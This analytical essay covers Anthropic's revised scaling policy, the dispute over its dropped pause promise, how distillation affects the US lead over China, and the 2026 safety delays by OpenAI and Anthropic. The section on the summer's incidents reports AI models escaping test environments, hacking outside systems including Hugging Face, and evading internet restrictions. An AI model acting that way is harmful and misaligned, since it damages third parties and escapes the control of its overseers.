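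Karnofsky also argued that the old policy would soon require safeguards that no company could build in time. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against thieves working for states once models reached the next levels of danger. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be similar. He cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

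In his account, a target that far out of reach also stopped motivating people. The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse had been difficult but achievable, and many departments had worked on them together because of the policy. For the next level, staff could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced such targets with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments.

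### How far narrow leads explain the change

Kaplan and Karnofsky disagree on how much competition mattered to the revision. Kaplan cited competitors directly. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. But he also wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

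If Anthropic had been a year ahead in February 2026, a pause to build protection against state-backed thieves would still have lasted longer than its lead, since that work might have taken several years. Even GPT-4 had a lead of less than a year. With no competitors, Anthropic could have taken as long as it needed. The problem therefore depended on competition, but a somewhat longer lead would not have solved it.

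The length of the lead matters more for safeguards that take months, because a company a year ahead could finish them before its rivals caught up. Anthropic had promised to pause for both kinds of safeguard, but it dropped that promise.

Another of Karnofsky's reasons hardly depends on having a lead. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it could not show that the risk was low. It also could not show that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects similarly long periods of uncertainty about other dangers. He thinks that if Anthropic paused as soon as it could not show that a model was safe, it would look alarmist and would not persuade governments to act. But he also thinks a company is more credible when it proposes a slowdown while in first place, so a lead would help somewhat.

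The timing also suggests that Anthropic was not defending a lead in released models. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index then, and again a year later when Anthropic published the new policy. Anthropic feared falling further behind, or losing a lead it had only inside the company. Narrow gaps made a long pause more damaging, but the main obstacle was that developing the safeguards would take far longer than any lead Anthropic could expect to have.

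### The dispute over a broken promise

Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He does not think Anthropic should have kept a bad policy merely because it had promised to, and he credits the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when it has good reason to.

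Anthropic's own wording supports Zvi. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Zvi also quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

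Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound them to the mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Habryka thinks the employees benefited because people objected less to their working at an AI company. He still agrees that the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

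Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He says he never expected such policies to produce a substantial voluntary pause. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

Two of his colleagues differ on how much to concede. Hubinger maintains that he had said where the lines were but had not said that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas admits that the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also accepts that the policy helped Anthropic recruit people who were worried about safety.

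The two sides agree on most of the facts. Anthropic's rules for amending the policy allowed the change, but the company had let people believe it would not use them this way. Whether it broke a promise depends on whether the promise included what its staff told people about the written terms. Employees answered critics by describing a stronger commitment than the written one, and Anthropic did not correct them, so the charge of breaking a promise is fair even though the company kept to the written terms.

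The dispute also matters for Appendix A, which Anthropic can amend in the same way. A promise that its maker can change is only as strong as it is hard to change. Karnofsky needed about a year to get the new version of the old policy adopted, and much of the remaining difficulty was public anger. He would like people to judge future changes on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. If they did, Anthropic would find it easier to drop Appendix A just when a long lead made it burdensome to follow.

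Zvi has already drawn that conclusion, calling version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in a follow-up post. He would prefer Anthropic's staff to say they intend to do something rather than that they have committed to it. But he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Its postponement seven months later tested his view, although he had not specified how long a pause would have to last to count.

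### What the pause promise was worth

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They think the old promise made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, because the public and perhaps regulators would have noticed. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. They doubt a Risk Report would get the same reaction, even if Anthropic concluded in it that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway.

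Chris Painter of METR also worries about losing a clear threshold for halting development. He told the journalist Billy Perrigo that danger might then increase gradually, without any single moment that causes alarm.

Williams and Freund became more favourable after comparing Anthropic's three options. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping the promise but using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much its own model added to the risk. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer this because they had never thought a pause likely and would rather a company be honest about what it will not do.

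This argument is persuasive for a pause lasting years but weaker for shorter ones. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to a fixed number of months whatever its rivals did, and admitted that it would not pause for longer. Williams and Freund suggest more modest unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability level. They also point out that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

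They value the Risk Reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally and for explaining its decisions to proceed. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published version. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed information important for judging the risk.

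In their view, whether Anthropic regains trust will depend on what it does under the new policy. It has met some of its goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October, almost three months early. These results show that Anthropic works towards the goals it publishes, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a costly delay, since it chose the goals partly because they were achievable.

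### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, dated 2 April, clarifies the threshold for AI research and states that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic said it had the same freedom under version 3.0.

The statement allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to, so it does not change any result in the table. It does make clear that Appendix A does not limit how cautious Anthropic can be. Williams and Freund had found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unconditional promises. The new wording allows a pause in that case but does not require one.

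Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and changed how it reports on individual models between Risk Reports. Anthropic's public log lists no change to Appendix A in any of these versions.

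The appendix is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the policy changes since the previous report under headings for two danger thresholds, the dates that reports cover, redactions and governance. None of the headings mentions the promises about competitors.

Anthropic's leaders have also described reasons to slow down that do not depend on a lead. In November, Amodei wrote that he considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company's founders told investors that safe development might require them to moderate the pace of progress, especially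 when AI itself is speeding it up. Neither statement is part of the policy or specifies what evidence would lead Anthropic to act.

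## Whether slowing down uses up a lead

Anthropic's rule, like most of the plans before it, assumes that a month of delay shortens the lead by a month. This is true only if the next developer keeps up its usual speed during the delay, but some followers may be fast only because someone is ahead of them.

ChinaTalk calls this effect *drafting*, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A developer drafts when it learns from a leader's models, methods and published results. The best-known way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a more capable model's answers. Followers can also use methods the leader has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

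### Two kinds of follower

An independent follower makes all its progress by itself, so if the leader is six months ahead and stops for three, the lead falls to three months. The lead stays the same once both are moving at the same speed again.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and half of a follower's progress comes from drafting behind the leader. If that half ends as soon as the leader stops, the follower slows to half its usual speed. During a three-month pause, the follower makes up only a month and a half, so the leader keeps a lead of four and a half months. The leader could stop for a year before the follower caught up, compared with six months if the follower were independent.

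This is the best case for the leader, because it assumes the follower has nothing left to learn from existing models. A follower six months behind still has six months' worth of better models to study. If it keeps learning from them as fast as before, it doesn't slow down during the leader's three-month delay, and the lead falls to three months.

A more realistic assumption is that drafting becomes less useful as the follower gets closer. Let g be the gap in months, and let the follower's speed, as a share of its usual speed, be

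1/2 + g/12.

The follower then moves at full speed when it is six months behind and at half speed when it is level. While the leader stands still, the gap after t months is

12e^(−t/12) − 6.

After three months the lead is 3.3 months, and after 8.3 months it is zero. But if the leader resumes after three months, it regains part of the lead it lost. The follower has less to learn than before and advances at only 78% of its usual speed, so a year later the lead is back to five months. The leader would regain none of the lost lead against an independent follower.

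### Delaying training and delaying release

These figures assume that the leader stops developing. If it goes on developing and only holds back its new models, the follower has just as little new material to learn from, but the leader keeps moving. The table gives the leader's lead after three months, counting the best models each side has built, released or not:

| What the leader does for three months | Independent follower | Drafting fades as the gap closes | Drafting stops at once |
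|---|---|---|---|
| Stops developing | 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Develops but releases nothing | 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.5 months |

In every column, holding back releases leaves the leader with a true lead three months longer than stopping development does. The lead in released models is the same in both rows, so customers would see the follower catching up either way. If the leader also held back every later model for three months, its true lead would gradually rise to nine months under the middle column's assumption, and its lead in released models would return to six.

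Anthropic's two delays in 2026 affected followers differently. When it held back Claude Mythos, it withheld the model a distiller would have wanted most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions, as one of the limits on distillation, that a company can keep its most powerful models to itself or to selected customers. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, its existing models stayed on sale, so followers lose nothing until months later, when the next model comes out behind schedule.

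A company that delays training can keep releasing models it has already built. If it does, the follower has new models to learn from throughout the delay, and the leader loses close to a full month of its lead for each month it waits.

### China's lag with and without drafting

Drafting matters most in the competition between the United States and China, because Chinese developers have far less computing power and copying is an easy way to make up for it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people discussing an American slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how far behind China is now, which is the usual question.

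In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draw on American companies' work. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The second builds on an analysis of computing power by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by six and a half months.

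The remaining six and a half months are close to the lag that Epoch AI observed. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't confirm the size of either part, because the lag would be the same if computing power were worth only ten months and distillation three and a half.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce. It suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than six and a half months, since followers also benefit from cheaper data, stolen secrets and news of promising methods. It also thinks comparing release dates understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies hold their best models longer before release.

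Other estimates similarly suggest that the American lead would be about twice as long without distillation. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic was campaigning for measures against distillation at the time. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double.

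Direct evidence of how much distillation helps is less clear. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model, a method called distillation. But the benefit varies widely between subjects, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed severalfold overall, which is not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic had disclosed "very mixed". Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

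ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a more telling case. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He reportedly argued that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions that ByteDance reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House.

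Zhang's argument affects how long a pause can safely last. How quickly a pause uses up the lead depends on China's speed, but the estimates of its lag measure only how far behind it is. A country that stayed 13 months behind by its own efforts would still be advancing as fast as the leader. If all American developers stopped, China would draw level in about six and a half months if it could build on what it had copied, but it might need 13 months if it first had to work out for itself how the copied abilities came about. Epoch AI takes the middle position that a follower can overtake only through its own innovations, but that catching up by other means makes this easier.

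### What a slowdown would cost the American lead

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing AI development in the United States. In the first, the government or AI companies limit inputs such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, each of the four doublings is worth about three and a quarter months. American companies would lose that much of their lead if they gave up half their computing power. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose six and a half months, roughly their whole present lead, unless China also slowed down for lack of new models to copy. This calculation doesn't cover a ban on using AI to do AI research, whose effect on the lead would depend on how much AI was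 speeding up the work.

In the second scenario, companies keep developing but hold new models back for longer to test them. If drafting saves Chinese developers six months and American companies add six months before each release, the effects roughly cancel out. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or possibly widen. However, delaying release does not reduce the risks of using the models internally.

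American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps least in programming, where customers must still see the code and the model's actions. A follower can copy both and check the code by running it. ChinaTalk thinks programming is also where China has gained most from following American companies, and it is the skill that matters most for AI that builds its own successors.

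These measures partly tested the theory in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai had missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one anonymous source partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. This is what one would expect if Z.ai had depended on drafting. But companies miss such targets for many reasons, and the same week Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claimed performed like much larger ones.

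Safeguards against distillation lengthen the leader's lead, but they also increase how much lead it gives up by pausing instead of carrying on. Take the follower that gets half its progress from drafting, and suppose that the leader is six months ahead and ends the drafting for good. If the leader keeps going for three months, its lead grows to seven and a half months. If it pauses for those three months, its lead falls to four and a half, so it gives up a full month of lead for each month of the pause. Without the safeguards, the lead would stay at six months if the leader kept going. If drafting stopped as soon as the leader did, a three-month pause would reduce the lead to four and a half months, a difference of only a month and a half.

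Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier towed by an American speedboat, who would slow down if the boat did. It suggests that American companies may regret cutting the rope, since Chinese developers would then have to learn to reach the frontier on their own.

### The national lead as a reserve

Many people in Washington think of the lead over China as a reserve of time that the country can build up and later use for caution, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024. Amodei made the idea explicit in a September 2026 passage that Qian quotes. He wrote that the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown exceeded it. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible.

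Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off China's access to overseas data centres and disrupted distillation. American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the second, the US government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

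Anthropic says a narrow gap between the United States and China would make caution harder, because companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products without proper safety testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks China would be more willing to negotiate about safety if the United States were far ahead.

The reasoning is similar to that of the 2013 race model, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. But Anthropic does not say how much of a two-year lead the United States should use for caution, or who would decide. In its favourable scenario, American companies are still pulling further ahead in 2028. A government might use that lead for caution, or might prefer to keep it.

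David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite lesson from nearly the same figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. She doubts that China's other strengths would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but a slowdown would not give it the advanced chips it needs to turn that power into better models.

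The government began to carry out part of Anthropic's programme in November 2026, with a rule requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. Each tenth of the rented power that the rule stops would set China's frontier computing power back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would set it back by more than five months. The delay to Chinese models would probably be smaller, because China could still learn from American ones.

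### Two objections to building up the reserve

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects much of Anthropic's case. He doubts that the next two years will be decisive, pointing out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Electricity took decades to change armies, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls look worse, because China has time to build its own chip industry in response.

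He also questions whether China would gain much from having equally good models. Chinese businesses are only about half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, and he thinks China is generally slower to adopt new technology. If so, a small American lead, or none, would be less dangerous than Anthropic suggests. This part of his argument is weakest if AI soon speeds up its own development, a possibility he discusses only briefly.

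Ding's objection that bears most directly on the idea of a reserve is that he is not convinced a large American lead produces safer outcomes. He cites the 2013 race model for support, but the passage he quotes concerns the number of competitors, not the distance between them. When capabilities are known, that model supports Anthropic's position. Later work by Stafford and colleagues would support Ding better, since in their model a hostile follower that is behind but still has a chance of winning may take greater risks than one that is level with the leader.

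Ding adds that stricter chip controls make cooperation on safety harder, especially if governments later want to use the chips to verify an agreement. So the controls may lengthen the lead but make a deal with China less likely. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much they lengthen the lead and what the United States does with it.

Scott Alexander accepts the idea of a race but argues that safety rules use up very little of the lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he assumes that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one to two years. He estimates that the rules then under discussion, such as publishing a safety policy and testing for dangerous abilities, would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another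 1%. Together, these costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

If a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years, cutting the advantage by 2% shortens the lead by three to six days. By the same conversion, letting China buy enough advanced chips to reduce the advantage to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander thinks people who fear losing the race should therefore worry about chip exports rather than safety rules. He also expects some safety rules to help the United States, because securing a data centre against an AI's escape also makes it harder for spies to break in.

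The conclusion would hold even if his estimate were ten times too low, since a 20% loss would be only five to ten weeks. But the estimate covers only testing and disclosure. A rule that made companies stop training for three months would cause a loss of far more than 2%, and the amount of drafting would matter again for a delay like that.

### Rival American companies

The argument that a pause uses up less of a lead than it seems to is much weaker between American companies. They have comparable computing power, so a leader can't rely on a sixteenfold advantage to rebuild its lead. They also have less to gain from distillation, because frontier developers have few better models to copy.

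Developers still learn from one another in other ways. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several others followed within months, sometimes with much less computing power. Researchers also talk to one another and change employers. But Epoch AI points out that this knowledge flows in both directions, so it doesn't favour the follower as strongly as distillation does. A company that paused would also keep learning from its rivals' releases, which might save it some work when it resumed.

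It is unknown how much of American companies' progress comes from drafting, or following one another's work. If the share is small, it makes little difference to how much of its lead a company loses by pausing. Suppose a company has the median lead of three months and stops for six weeks. If its rivals progressed independently, it would have a month and a half left. If a tenth of their progress came from drafting and that part stopped as soon as the company paused, it would have about five days more. The share would have to be as high as half for the company to keep two and a quarter months.

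A country's lead over its rivals doesn't protect a company that pauses alone. In November 2026, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index, with nearly every other Western frontier developer in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If Anthropic had stopped, OpenAI or Google would have passed it long before any Chinese company did.

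For the same reason, a delay by one company would do little to slow China. If Anthropic held back its models, Chinese developers could still learn from those of other American companies. ChinaTalk's argument therefore applies to a slowdown by all the leading American developers. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could impose such a slowdown by regulation without first reaching an agreement with China.

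## What developers gave up when they delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed frontier models for safety reasons. The delays have lasted from two weeks to about seven months, and most held up only one stage of the work.

### GPT-4, with no rival close behind

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had spent those months testing GPT-4 and improving its safeguards. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behaviour.

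OpenAI gave up little by delaying GPT-4. No other company was selling a comparable model, and Anthropic was holding back its first chatbot for much of that time. OpenAI was winning customers with ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, while it tested GPT-4. The public also had some early access to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 18 months before another company released a model that matched it on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI used up about seven months of that lead before releasing GPT-4. Its true lead was shorter than 18 months, because rivals also finish their models some time before releasing them.

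OpenAI also looked into waiting longer. It asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up the AI race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. If OpenAI had done so and its rivals had kept to the same schedule, it would still have released GPT-4 more than five months before anyone matched it.

### Four months of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not put them on general sale until June. Amodei gave his account of the delay in a post on X on 21 October, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered the models only to selected partners, so that they could work on cyber defence before everyone had access to models this good at hacking.

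Amodei wrote that selling the models to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch AI's data make this plausible. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, during the wait. Anthropic's public version, Claude Fable 5, was about level with GPT-5.5 Pro when it came out in June, and OpenAI did not clearly pass it until it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the February model was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic could have led the public rankings for about seven months instead of about three.

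The February model may have been weaker than the one Anthropic sold in June. An earlier release would also have given rivals a better model to learn from, so OpenAI might have caught up sooner.

The four months cost Anthropic mainly its lead in released models, because it could keep using Mythos for its own research.

The loss is also hard to see in Anthropic's revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when Mythos was not on general sale until June. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, when the public version was on sale throughout. Anthropic might have grown even faster in the second quarter if Mythos had been on sale in the spring.

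In return, many companies secured their systems before Mythos-class models became widely available, according to Amodei. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. Defenders therefore had up to eight months between the first Mythos-class model and a Chinese model that nearly matched it. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches.

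### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The next delays followed security failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them with internet access.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* links the pause to new safety practices that OpenAI introduced after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

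OpenAI's decision to stop was the closest thing in 2026 to a pause at a danger threshold. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, which called for a halt in development. But OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, and the attack on Hugging Face had already given it a strong reason to stop, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the decision.

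OpenAI still held first place after the pause. Astra began reaching customers in early September and immediately topped Epoch AI's index. The pause may even have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without it.

Anthropic at first said, on 14 August, that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause therefore probably began before the 14 August statement or soon after it. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pause some training without believing that its safety policy requires it to.

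Anthropic also gave up product work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its pretraining researchers to safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, so each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone. If two developers a month apart both stop for two weeks, they are still a month apart afterwards, and only a third developer that keeps going gains on them. The two pauses coincided because the companies' models had caused similar incidents in the same month, not because the companies had arranged it.

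OpenAI stopped again in September. It said that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September, it had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause. It must have lifted or narrowed the pause by then, because it could not have finished and tested a new model under the restrictions it had described. Customers waited between two and seven weeks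 longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October it had intended to release GPT-6.1.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident and before OpenAI had announced its pause. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October, while OpenAI had no new Astra to offer.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing the frontier that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

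Amodei described two other kinds of delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters it uses to detect misuse were not good enough for more capable ones. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei did not give the length of either delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it had not begun to train, while its hold on releases has no fixed length. Press reports did not always distinguish the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model.

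Anthropic also moved technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved in the preceding months, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. The second group was about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, but it was probably a much larger share of those who build new models. Moving them could slow Anthropic down for longer than six weeks.

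Anthropic currently loses much less by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra work the new model would have let them do. That would be 1.4 days of work at the old pace if the new model made them 10% faster, and 14 days if it doubled their speed.

A developer therefore gives up more by waiting as AI takes over more of the research, and the danger the rule addresses grows at the same time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

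Anthropic's main rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models the next day. Most of these launches came before the news of Anthropic's delay, and developers train models months before releasing them, so the launches do not show how the rivals would have responded to that news.

Google's statements suggest that development is speeding up. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap in ability to self-improvement. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, but Tech Trenches points out that it contained no numerical threshold or timetable.

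### What the six weeks cost

Delaying pretraining doesn't reduce a company's sales until the next model would have been ready. Anthropic could keep selling the models it had already trained, and in early November it released two more. It will lose sales in 2027 if the next model arrives six weeks late and customers choose a competitor's instead.

Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue by delaying a model. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If offering an older model for six weeks reduced its revenue by 5% over that time, it would lose about $390 million.

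Anthropic can afford a delay. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it is training a new model. But it can use many of those chips to serve customers or do safety research in the meantime.

A lasting loss of position would be more serious. Zvi attributes the third quarter's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, even a few months with a less attractive model can noticeably slow a company's growth.

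Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

Shareholders who disliked the delay would also have had trouble stopping it. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This makes it easier for the founders to choose a costly delay but doesn't require them to.

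### Whether near-parity kept the delays short

If near-parity made delay impossible, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have stopped anything in the second half of 2026, when their best released models were almost level. Both did, and Anthropic did so at least once without an incident. The table compares the main delays:

| Delay | Position at the time | Stage held up | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
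| GPT-4, 2022–23 | No comparable rival on sale | Release | About seven months | Planned testing |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | Months ahead by Anthropic's account, but behind OpenAI on released models | General release | Four months | Hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Level with OpenAI | Some training | Several weeks | Incidents |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Level with Anthropic | Some training | Two weeks, with one run held until 28 August | Incidents and test results |
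| OpenAI, September 2026 | Level with Anthropic | Training, testing and tool use | Under eight weeks in full | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | Level with Anthropic | Release | Cancelled; successor came in November | Test results |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Level with OpenAI | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Planned security and alignment work |

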